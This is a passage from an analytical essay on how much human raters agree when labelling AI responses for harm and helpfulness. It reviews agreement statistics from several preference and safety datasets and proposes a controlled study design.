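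Common training methods ignore these distinctions. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two datasets, the models favored one answer about as strongly in diverging pairs as in pairs where raters agreed. An AI judge likewise picked a winner in 74 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and in 73 percent of those where raters agreed on a preference. A developer who looks only at these outputs can't tell whether raters disagreed, or whether a disagreement was about animal cruelty or bullet points.

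### Tasks with checkable answers

If missed errors cause much of the disagreement, raters should agree more when they can check the answer. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One response said the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. Raters who do the calculation will get 20, though they may still disagree about how much credit an attempt deserves.

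The available figures don't show higher agreement on checkable tasks. In HelpSteer3, weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use AI tools. However, the kappa figures all come from filtered ratings, which leave little room for a difference between tasks. Raters of code also had to consider its style and whether it had enough comments, as well as whether it worked.

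The initial HelpSteer2 ratings are more informative than the final ones because the researchers had not yet filtered them. Raters agreed about as much on correctness (kappa = 0.472) as on helpfulness (0.465). They may have treated the two as almost the same question, since the scores had a correlation of 0.94 in the final dataset. Raters agreed less on verbosity (0.342), even though length is easy to see, and least on coherence (0.169). Kappa tends to be lower when most ratings are similar, which may partly explain the low figure for coherence. Most answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the final data.

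So a checkable answer may not help much if raters don't check it, or if they check it but give most weight to something else. It does give them a way to settle disagreements if they can discuss them, but raters who work alone can't.

### Experts rating empathy

Empathy is a harder test of whether people can agree about a positive quality, because there are no correct answers to check ratings against. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. They used four sets of questions, some existing and some new, with 21 criteria in total, and applied each set to 50 of the conversations. Three experts rated every conversation. The table gives the median of the weighted kappas for the three pairs of experts.

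| What the experts rated | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 |
| Attempts to explore the person's experiences | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 |
| Effort put into the reply | 0.66 |
| Making the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six criteria) | 0.55 to 0.65 |
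| Emotional support | 0.59 |
| Empathy, as a single rating | 0.53 |
| Warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.49 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Validating the person's emotions | 0.39 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.28 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a suggestion, and less about what someone intended or felt. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each criterion is defined. Whether a quality was good or bad seems to have mattered less, since agreement was much higher for practical advice than for dismissing someone's emotions. The low figure for fluency may be another effect of prevalence, if nearly every reply was easy to read.

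These experts had little or no joint training, so practice with a shared guide might have raised their agreement further. More concrete questions could also raise agreement, but they change what people are agreeing about. For example, two experts can agree that a reply contains advice but disagree about whether it should.

Crowdworkers often rated the same conversations differently from the experts. Their median kappa with the experts across all 21 criteria, calculated from the published figures, was 0.33, and their average ratings were higher on 18. In one conversation, a supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others labeled it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding.

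The experts' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were better judges of benefit. Three experts can agree about how well a reply follows the principles of good listening without knowing whether it made anyone feel better. On six of the criteria, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received, and the crowdworkers' ratings matched theirs better (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect, though, that both crowdworkers and support-seekers gave generous scores to be polite.

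### When the answers express different values

Preference datasets could understate how much people disagree about helpfulness, because AI models tend to write answers that express similar values, and raters can't disagree about values that none of the answers express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. They sorted the answers along two dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from tradition (religion, family and authority) to reason and individual choice, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression and tolerance. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four answers from the same model included none that leaned toward tradition, or none that leaned toward security.

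The researchers therefore hand-curated a set of AI-generated answers that did differ in values and showed them to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests and, for each, chose among two answers with opposing values, a balanced answer, and a standard answer from the Llama 3.3 model. When the researchers set aside choices of the standard answer, average preferences were near the middle in every country, but many people leaned clearly to one side. Differences were much more noticeable within countries than between them. This is better evidence of conflicting values than anything in HelpSteer2, although people often chose the standard answer over the value-laden ones. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, and Indians 35 percent.

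Even a disagreement about values can be fairly easy to accommodate. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group wants an answer that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If raters from both groups had to pick the better answer, they would disagree almost completely, and kappa would be low. But each group could get the answer it wants without taking anything from the other, and both might agree that a grieving person should receive comfort in a form that means something to them. People can therefore disagree about which answer is more helpful while broadly agreeing about what benefits people. To find out how contested a benefit is, researchers could ask raters whether they would object to someone else receiving the answer they rejected. Many people would probably object to the list of ways to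 hit a pet, but few would mind a stranger getting a longer answer about necklaces.

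## Studies that rate the same responses for harm and helpfulness

Most of the agreement figures so far come from studies of either harm or helpfulness, each with its own raters, material and questions. A gap between the figures could therefore be due to harm itself or to the way researchers asked about it, which is the issue in premise 2. A few projects have collected both kinds of judgment, sometimes about the same responses.

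### The gap in Llama 2

The figures that seem to favor premise 1 most come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's Llama 2 models. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2 for both qualities, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness and from 0.70 to 0.95 for safety.

But the raters did different tasks. For helpfulness, they compared responses from two models on a seven-point scale. For safety, they graded one response at a time on a five-point scale, and the responses came from about 2,000 prompts written to provoke violations. The gap could therefore come from the prompts, or from the difference between rating single responses and comparing two.

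The safety scale also measured helpfulness. Its two lowest grades were for violations and its three highest were for safe responses, which raters graded partly by how helpful they were. If a model rarely broke the rules, most of its ratings would fall in the top three grades, where any disagreement would not be about harm.

AC2 can be high despite such disagreement. Suppose two raters consider every response safe and each pick one of the three upper grades at random. AC2 calculated over all five grades would be 0.78 with quadratic weights and 0.56 with linear weights. It would be 0 if they picked at random from the whole scale. A score of 0.78 is within Meta's range for safety, even though these raters agree only that no response is a violation.

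Touvron and colleagues found lower reliability for models with more violations, as one would expect if the rarity of violations was raising the scores. The table shows the agreement between two hypothetical raters who label each response "violation" or "safe". Each rater catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe responses, and their mistakes are independent.

| Share of responses that are violations | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
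|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 85% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

These two raters would cover nearly all of Meta's range for safety with no change in how well they recognize a violation, and kappa would move in the opposite direction.

The range of agreement on helpfulness also depended on which models were compared. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good and highest when one was clearly better. Touvron and colleagues warn that the subjectivity of the guidelines and of individual raters affects their safety results, and that the content standards were probably biased toward their own models.

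### Three judgments of the same answers

*BeaverTails* comes closer to a fair comparison because it used one pool of raters and one set of answers for both criteria. Ji and colleagues published an agreement rate for each of three judgments, and the approximate kappas in the table were calculated from those rates.

| Judgment | Type | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe or unsafe? | Absolute | 81.68% | 0.63 |
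| Which answer is more helpful? | Comparative | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is more harmless? | Comparative | 60.91% | 0.22 |

For the safety labels, chance agreement is about 51 percent, calculated from the published share of unsafe labels, 55.36 percent. Because the labels are so evenly divided, AC1 is 0.64, almost the same as kappa. For the comparisons, the calculation assumes that raters never declared a tie, so chance agreement is 50 percent. If they had declared ties a fifth of the time, the kappas would still be close, at about 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.39 for harmlessness.

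The third row shows that when raters compared the same answers on both criteria, they agreed slightly less about harm than about helpfulness, with kappas only 0.03 apart. The kappa for harm is 0.41 lower for the comparison than for the label. The first two rows show far more agreement about harm, but a gap that large appears only when the type of question changes along with the criterion, which is strong evidence against premise 2.

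The ranking rules should also have raised agreement about harmlessness, because raters had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. If both raters saw the same first-stage labels, they would automatically agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. Raters could flag a label they thought was wrong and rank by their own view, but the research team then re-evaluated and corrected those comparisons.

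The published rate is too low for this advantage to have been large. If 10 percent of pairs were mixed and raters always agreed on them, they must have agreed on only 57 percent of the rest. If 22 percent were mixed, they agreed on the rest no more often than chance. Yet with 55 percent of answers unsafe, pairing answers at random would make 49 percent of pairs mixed. Answers to the same question probably tend to share a label, since some questions are much more likely than others to elicit unsafe answers. That could reduce the share of mixed pairs, but the correlation between two answers' labels would have to be at least 0.56 to keep it below 22 percent. Alternatively, raters of the same pair may have seen different first-stage labels, which would have made the rule much less effective at producing agreement.

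Defenders of premise 1 can reasonably reply that when two answers are both perfectly safe, raters may have no basis for ranking them on harmlessness and so have to guess. Guessing lowers agreement even when the raters' values don't conflict. It affects helpfulness rankings less, because two safe answers can still differ in helpfulness.

If raters guessed on every pair of safe answers and no pairs were mixed, they would have agreed on about 70 percent of the pairs with two unsafe answers, compared with 62 percent for helpfulness. If 10 percent of pairs were mixed, agreement on pairs with two unsafe answers would also be 62 percent. So the results don't show that people agree less about harm, but even on assumptions that favor the defender, the advantage for harm in a comparison is much smaller than the first two rows suggest.

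Raters may have agreed more about safety labels partly because some questions were far more dangerous than others. Someone who labels answers one at a time sees many different questions, and two raters can often agree on a label largely because of what the user asked. A comparison removes this source of agreement because both answers respond to the same question. The differences between answers may also have been subtle or hard to interpret. A small language model wrote the answers, with its randomness turned up for variety, and they averaged only 61 words.

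The written list of fourteen harms is another possible cause. Raters could label an answer by checking it against the list, but they couldn't use the list to decide which of two unsafe answers is worse. For example, a reply that insults an ethnic group and one that explains how to steal a car are both unsafe, so to rank them, raters have to weigh one kind of harm against another.

*BeaverTails* has no absolute ratings of helpfulness, so it can't show whether raters would agree on them as often as they agree on harm. If raters had also labeled each answer "helpful" or "unhelpful", ideally with a similar list of faults to check, they might have agreed on 80 percent of those labels too. Or they might have agreed on only 65 percent, which would be evidence that people share a sense of where harm begins but not of where helpfulness does.

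Raters recorded how certain they were about each label and ranking, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those scores could help separate guesses from real disputes. If agreement about harmlessness were much higher when both raters felt certain, guessing would be a good explanation for the low overall rate. If confident raters often chose opposite answers, the defender's reply would be much weaker.

### When only the question format changes

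If the type of question explains the gap in *BeaverTails*, it should matter elsewhere too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people judge the same responses in two formats. They took 720 items, each a conversation with two possible responses, from the comparisons that Bai and colleagues published. Half came from the helpful part and half from the harmless part.

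The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. In one task, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, done at a different time and in a different order, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said how much better their choice was. Two people rated each item. After an hour of training, which touched on helpfulness, harmlessness and false statements, they judged "quality" however they understood it.

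Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for preferences. NVIDIA's raters showed the same pattern for helpfulness in HelpSteer2. These results could support premise 1. If format hardly affects agreement about quality or helpfulness, an absolute helpfulness label in *BeaverTails* might also have had a kappa of only about 0.25. The 0.63 for safety labels would then reflect something specific to harm.

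However, agreement fell when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the single ratings into preferences by checking which response in each pair had the higher rating. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.38 for the preferences. The judgments were the same, but the second calculation ignored agreement that one conversation had better responses overall than another. Including that kind of agreement could also have raised the figure for the safety labels in *BeaverTails*. But the drop here is only 0.10, compared with a gap of 0.41 in *BeaverTails*, and part of it may come from subtracting one noisy rating from another. Something else must explain most of the *BeaverTails* gap, perhaps the written list, the guessing between safe answers or a shared sense of where harm begins.

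The format changed which items people disagreed about. Ratings of single responses differed by at least three points for 9.8 percent of responses, and preferences differed by that much for 13 percent of pairs. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in both formats.

Raters were also inconsistent with themselves. The preference implied by a person's ratings of individual responses matched the one they stated directly in 60 percent of cases, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Two different people stated the same preference in 59 percent of cases. After correction for chance, people agreed with themselves somewhat more than with others (0.50 against 0.40). This difference is small, so much of the disagreement between people may come from each rater's own inconsistency.

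These figures combine items from the helpful and harmless parts of the data. Separating the two parts wouldn't compare agreement about harm with agreement about helpfulness, because raters judged "quality" in both. The parts also cover different topics, which could explain any difference in agreement between them. In their audit of the full dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues used software to find the main topics in each part. The helpful part was about things like cooking, history and holidays, and the harmless part was about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic they shared was the ordinary back-and-forth between a person and an assistant.

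### When "harmful" and "unhelpful" exclude each other

The audit also covered both harm and helpfulness, but in a single question, in which the auditors labeled each response acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. They had developed these categories themselves by reading 400 conversations. Their kappa was 0.50, which corresponds to about 70 percent raw agreement given the share of responses they reported in each category.

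Some of the auditors' disagreements were over whether to label a response harmful or unhelpful. Suppose someone asks for an insulting joke about immigrants, and the model produces a muddled sentence with a slur in it. Two auditors might agree that the sentence is both useless and offensive, yet one might label it unhelpful and the other harmful, because each response can go in only one category. The kappa of 0.50 therefore can't be divided into agreement about harm and agreement about helpfulness. Separate absolute ratings for harm and helpfulness would have let the auditors record what they agreed on.

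### A small check with both criteria

More recently, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons on both criteria from the same people. Their paper, *SHARD*, presents a way to train language models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. To check the AI judge that evaluated their results, they paired the original response to each of 50 sensitive prompts with the new one. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair, choosing the more helpful response and the more harmless one, with ties allowed.

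For helpfulness, the kappa was 0.48, and all three workers gave different answers for only one of the 50 pairs. Three people choosing at random would all differ about 22 percent of the time. Manoranjan and colleagues marked helpfulness as having a kappa above 0.4 and left harmlessness unmarked, so the kappa for harmlessness was presumably no higher than 0.4. If so, the workers agreed less about harmlessness than about helpfulness, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 1.

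This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs and because both responses were probably harmless in most of them. On prompts from the same collection, the AI judge rated more than 90 percent of comparisons as ties on harmlessness for every model tested. If people chose "tie" 85 percent of the time and agreed on 80 percent of pairs, their kappa would be only about 0.25.

The AI judge's results show how the rarity of harm can inflate agreement about it when nobody corrects for chance. The judge matched the majority of workers on 81.6 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 75.5 percent of helpfulness comparisons. These percentages fit 40 and 37 matches out of 49, so the gap may be only three comparisons. Two other AI judges agreed with the first on 94.8 to 99.7 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 74.0 to 91.8 percent of helpfulness comparisons. But if two judges each declare a tie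 97 percent of the time, they will match about 94 percent of the time by chance.

### Separate scores in MultiPref

MultiPref's data could test premise 1 on a larger scale. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with four people judging each pair. Zhang and colleagues reported a low kappa for the overall choice between responses, but that doesn't show how much people agreed on each criterion.

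In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the separate scores to test whether a person's overall choice follows from their own judgments. Under their rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6 percent) when applied to that person's own scores, and in 780 cases (28.8 percent) when applied to the average scores of the other three raters.

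Averaging the other raters' scores didn't cause the difference. The increase was 29.4 percentage points when using just one other rater's scores, on a slightly smaller set of cases. So people almost always chose in line with their own scores, and much of their disagreement about which response was better overall was already present in those scores.

This doesn't show that people share the same priorities. The rule picks a winner only when no criterion favors the other response, so someone who cares mainly about harm and someone who cares mainly about helpfulness should make the same choice. The result does make different priorities a less likely explanation for these disagreements. Two people could give identical scores and still choose different winners because one puts safety first, but here the scores themselves differed.

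The 28.8 percent combines all three criteria, so it could come mostly from helpfulness and little from harmlessness. Anyone with the individual scores could calculate agreement for each criterion separately. They would need to report how often people declared a tie on harmlessness, for the reason *SHARD* illustrates, and to separate provocative requests from ordinary ones, because responses to provocative requests are more likely to differ in harm.

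### A fair test of harm against helpfulness

A fair test would ask about both criteria in both formats, using the same collection of responses.

| | One response at a time | Two responses side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Is this response harmful? | Which response is more harmful? |
| Helpfulness | Is this response unhelpful? | Which response is more unhelpful? |

Asking about unhelpfulness keeps the wording parallel, because raters then look for faults in both cases. The answer options should also match, so if raters can declare a tie on harm, they should be able to declare one on helpfulness.

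Researchers should include both ordinary and provocative requests in the collection and report results for each separately. Provocative requests produce responses that differ widely in harm, while ordinary ones produce responses that differ mainly in helpfulness, so testing only one kind would favor one criterion. For the absolute ratings, a separate panel could choose a sample with as many unhelpful responses as harmful ones, without relying on blatant examples of either.

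Prevalence is harder to equalize for the comparisons, because agreement depends on how far apart the two responses are, and differences in harm and helpfulness have no common unit. Choosing pairs on which a panel agreed equally about both would predetermine the result. A better study would take two responses to each request without regard to either criterion and accept whatever differences they have. Its results would describe how much people agree about the responses that models actually produce, which is a narrower claim than one about harm and helpfulness in general.

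Instructions should be equally detailed for harm and helpfulness. One version of the test could leave "harmful" and "unhelpful" undefined, and another could give raters a list of fourteen harms or fourteen ways to be unhelpful. Comparing the two would show how much of the high agreement about safety labels in *BeaverTails* came from having a list.

The raters should come from the same pool, and researchers should randomly assign each person to one of the four questions, because people who judge both criteria may let a general impression decide both answers. In Petrova and colleagues' data on conversations with two models, Pan and colleagues found only 238 of 30,425 comparisons in which someone preferred one model on trust, ethics and safety and the other model on the three other criteria. Frequent ties on safety explain part of this, but some people may have preferred their favorite model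 on every criterion because they liked it overall. Some raters should also answer the same question again a few weeks later, because raters who change their own answers can't be expected to agree with other people.

The test would have to be much larger than the check in *SHARD*. Suppose two people answer each question, the options are evenly balanced, and kappa is around 0.25. The test would then need about 1,500 items per question to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a kappa difference of 0.10 between harm and helpfulness at the 5 percent significance level.

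If premises 1 and 2 are both true, kappa should be higher for harm than for helpfulness in both columns, whether or not raters have a list of harms. If kappa is higher for harm only when raters have a list and judge one response at a time, the list is the more likely cause. If it is higher for single responses even without a list, but not for comparisons, people probably agree on where harm begins but not on which harms are worse.

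## What agreement and disagreement show about raters' values

Premise 3 of the argument from agreement is that higher agreement shows less dependence on contested values. This inference is unreliable because raters can disagree when their values don't conflict, by making mistakes or misreading instructions, and raters with opposing values can give the same label because they are following a rule they were given.

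### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differing values

The DIVE dataset includes an AI-generated image from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", in which the man looks as though he is covered in blood. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 raters gave violence as a reason for finding the image harmful, while four called it not harmful.

Those four people may have had different reasons. One may have clicked through without looking closely. Another may have relied on the prompt, which mentions paint, while most people judged only the picture. A third may have seen what looked like a bloodied man and believed that such a picture harms nobody. Only this last rater's values would differ from the majority's.

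Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these sources of disagreement operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. A developer can reduce mistakes by training raters and fix ambiguity by rewriting the policy, but when raters' values differ, the developer has to decide whose views to include. Developers who settle every disagreement by majority vote treat all three sources the same way.

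*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier research on toxic comments and traces disagreement to differences between raters, problems in the comments, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. The first category covers more than differences in values. It includes people who don't know the language well, and people who claim to live in the United States because the work pays better there and then misunderstand American expressions. It also includes people whose beliefs change, so a rater who labels the same comment differently a year later may have changed their mind rather than been careless.

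Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to tell these apart in principle. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise and time, whereas disagreement from people's own beliefs and opinions should stay the same. With the image of the sleeping man, researchers could tell raters that the red substance is paint and ask them to judge only what a viewer would see. If raters still disagreed, their values would be a more likely cause.

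Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values in practice. Their example is a policy that an AI system's output should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but making it precise would mean choosing between rival ideas of freedom and equality, and writers sometimes leave an instruction unclear to avoid that kind of dispute.

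This matters for premise 3 because the mix of reasons for disagreement can differ between harm and helpfulness. In *BeaverTails*, raters disagreed about 18 percent of safety labels and 38 percent of helpfulness comparisons. Suppose conflicting values caused two thirds of the safety disagreements and a quarter of the helpfulness disagreements. Values would then divide raters on about 12 percent of safety labels and 9 percent of helpfulness comparisons, so the safety labels would depend more on contested values even though raters agreed on them more often. These proportions are invented but plausible. In the examples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, people often disagreed about helpfulness because of length, format or an unclear request.

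### Working out a rater's rules from their labels

Oesterling and colleagues trained a small, readable model to imitate each rater. They didn't ask raters for their reasons because explanations take time to collect and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

They first had a language model go through a collection of texts and list every word or phrase that might bear on safety. Merging near-duplicates left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". They then recorded which concepts each text contained. The concepts describe only what is in a text, such as a mention of a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful, because raters may disagree about that.

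The researchers then fitted a model to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total weight of the concepts in a text reaches a threshold. The other version is a list of rules, each joining a few concepts with "and", and it predicts "unsafe" if a text satisfies any rule. Researchers can compare two raters by looking for rules that appear on only one rater's list.

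To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told the language model GPT-4o to label responses as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The models fitted to these labels recovered the difference. The researchers also fitted models to five language models' labels of *BeaverTails* responses about drugs and weapons. These fitted models matched 71 to 83 percent of the labels not used in the fitting, so simple rules can reproduce most of a rater's labels but leave a fair number unexplained.

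Oesterling and colleagues then compared each human rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, using the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES. Some raters labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. The instructions asked only about the reply, so the researchers count this as a mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover these cases, so the researchers classify them as ambiguity.

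These findings lend some support to the view that people agree about harm. Some of the low agreement in DICES came from people answering the wrong question, and clearer instructions might have removed it without changing anyone's values. But the cases classified as ambiguity may be partly about values too. Someone who thinks a chatbot does wrong by changing the subject after a racist remark may believe that silence amounts to consent. With clearer instructions, that person would know which label to give but would still hold that belief.

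Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group, and they treat differences between groups as evidence of differing values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. People with a college education labeled the advice to drink tea for a cough unsafe, while people with a high school education or less labeled it safe.

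The second example shows how hard it is to infer values from labels. College graduates may care more about caution, but they may also have different beliefs about when a cough is dangerous. Oesterling and colleagues say that their method identifies what people disagree about but not why. They also found that some rules specific to one group were just different descriptions of conversations that both groups had labeled the same way.

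Their models also leave out, almost entirely, reasons for judging a text safer. Each concept can count only toward "unsafe", because they assume that nothing in a text makes it safer. This makes it difficult to represent a rater who usually objects to a slur but excuses it in a history lesson. Such exceptions often depend on people's values, since nearly everyone dislikes the slur but people disagree about when it is acceptable to repeat it.

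### What raters write in their comments

The comments Wang and colleagues collected give more direct evidence of the raters' reasons. The 637 people who rated the DIVE images could add a comment to any rating, and they left 5,372. A third of the raters left none, while 90 left more than 20 each, accounting for at least 35 percent of the total. The comments are therefore useful for finding possible reasons but unreliable for estimating how common each reason is.

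Many comments describe problems that have little to do with values. In 168 comments, people said they were confused, for instance because they couldn't tell what they were looking at. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, or marked an image down because it didn't match its prompt. The instructions were to concentrate on the image, but some people also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes." If two raters shared that opinion but only one remembered the instruction, they could give different labels.

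In other comments, people expressed their own moral views, even though the instructions about harm were neutral. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for six kinds of moral concern, including care (protecting others from suffering), equality and purity (which they connect with disgust). The model found moral language in 24.4 percent of the comments, compared with 7 percent of the prompts and none of the instructions.

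Comments about care and purity went with higher harm ratings and slightly lower agreement. Care is the moral concern closest to the ordinary idea of harm, so its link with lower agreement is the opposite of what we would expect if raters agreed most when they were thinking about protecting others. The effect was small, though, and images that prompt people to write about suffering may be harder to judge in other ways.

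### How a written rule produces agreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one view into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it, so that a model trained on the labels will apply the same view to new cases. In the paper's experiment, raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more than raters who gave their own views.

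In descriptive annotation, disagreement may show that people hold different beliefs, whereas in prescriptive annotation it shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines don't settle the case. When two raters correctly follow a prescriptive rule, their matching labels reflect the rule, and both raters may privately think it is wrong.

Many projects have raters both follow guidelines and use their own judgment, and the labels don't show which a rater relied on. Two people may both mark a response unsafe, one because of a guideline and the other out of personal conviction. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters don't usually keep track of the guidelines they use. The paper proposes that they record the relevant guidelines with each label, which would at least show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

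The safety labels in *BeaverTails* were largely prescriptive. Ji and colleagues hired their raters through a labeling company, which kept 70 of about 200 candidates. To qualify, a candidate had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90 percent of a test. Candidates whose idea of harm differed much from the researchers' therefore had to set it aside to be hired.

Even so, the researchers rejected every batch of labels for the first two weeks, and the company asked for urgent meetings. Raters and researchers disagreed about how far an answer's correctness should affect its harmlessness, and about how an assistant should handle sensitive topics such as marijuana legalization and gun control. Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria had been too simple. They divided harm into fourteen categories for raters to check separately and moved the ranking of answers to a later stage. Over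 two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent.

This is agreement between the raters and the researchers' standards, not between one rater and another. If two raters each give the researchers' safe-or-unsafe answer 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will match each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of labels. The published agreement between raters is 81.68 percent. The quality checks may have covered more than the safety labels, so the close match could be a coincidence. But it means that raters could agree about safety this often only because they learned the same standard.

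We can't tell from the raters' match with the researchers how much they agreed with each other before their training. If each rater departed from the researchers' standard independently, a 65 percent match with the researchers would imply that two raters matched each other about 55 percent of the time. But the raters may have shared a view of marijuana or gun control that the researchers rejected, in which case they would have agreed much more often. The rise in the figures would then mean that one shared view had replaced another.

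The guidelines contain many contestable judgments. They list encouraging users to take part in demonstrations under violence and crime. They state that some accurate statistics about racial groups can be highly controversial and need careful handling. They class commenting on public figures and eating dog meat as controversial topics, on which answers should stay neutral. Yet they count a false account of what happened on January 6, 2021 as safe, on the grounds that the error doesn't involve safety, law or morality. Two raters who apply these rules to an answer about a protest march can agree perfectly even if their own views on protest differ.

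Not every written rule has this effect. Ji and colleagues also gave raters guidance for ranking answers by harmlessness, which was to prefer answers with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. Agreement on that ranking was only 61 percent. An answer can be more neutral but carry more legal risk, and raters had no guidance on which matters more.

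### Definitions hundreds of lines long

If a short rule leaves too much open to interpretation, developers can write a longer one. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco, which supplies moderation tools to other companies. They call each definition a constitution, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

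They gave human raters and language models the constitutions and had them label 392 conversations from a test of harmful requests. The table shows how often three raters were not unanimous about whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show how often two raters would give the same label. When three raters split over a yes-or-no label, one of the three pairs still agrees.

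| Type of harm | People not unanimous, per 1,000 | Models not unanimous, per 1,000 | Agreement between two people | Agreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 80% | 94% |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 97% | 97% |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 98% | 99% |

For non-violent crime, the rates correspond to about 118 conversations for people and 33 for models. For harassment, the gap is about two conversations. The test has no category for hate speech, so high agreement on hate speech may mainly reflect how few conversations involved it.

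Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people gave one label and most of the models gave another. Some people mistakenly treated the categories as alternatives, so they marked a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. People also marked death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, although the constitution excluded both. Berlin and Swanda count these as failures to apply the constitution. But someone who had read it carefully might still think a death threat is harmful even if it names no one, and we can't tell from the label alone whether the person forgot the rule or disagreed with it.

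They attribute people's difficulties to memory, since nobody can hold hundreds of lines of exceptions in mind while reading a conversation. This is plausible, and it limits how much developers can increase agreement among human raters by adding rules.

To measure how much the extra detail matters, they had language models label everyday ChatGPT conversations using either a paragraph-long definition or the full constitution. On whether a conversation contained harassing material, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about 47.2 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 1.5 with the constitution. Part of this improvement may come from a narrower definition, because the constitution excludes several things that the paragraph seemed to cover, such as abuse of fictional characters and hostility toward the AI itself. Models that flag fewer conversations have less room to disagree. If two models each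 flag one conversation in 1,000, for example, they can disagree about at most two.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence of what people value. Berlin and Swanda point out that the models came from different companies but may have learned similar tendencies in training. Even if they hadn't, their agreement would show only that the document determines an answer. Cisco has not published the constitutions, so outsiders can't judge whether they would accept those answers.

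Berlin and Swanda wrote the harassment constitution by combining a public description, a workbook for human raters and a set of instructions for a language model. These sources contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's work counts as harassment. The team debated each contradiction and wrote down a ruling, which every later rater worked from.

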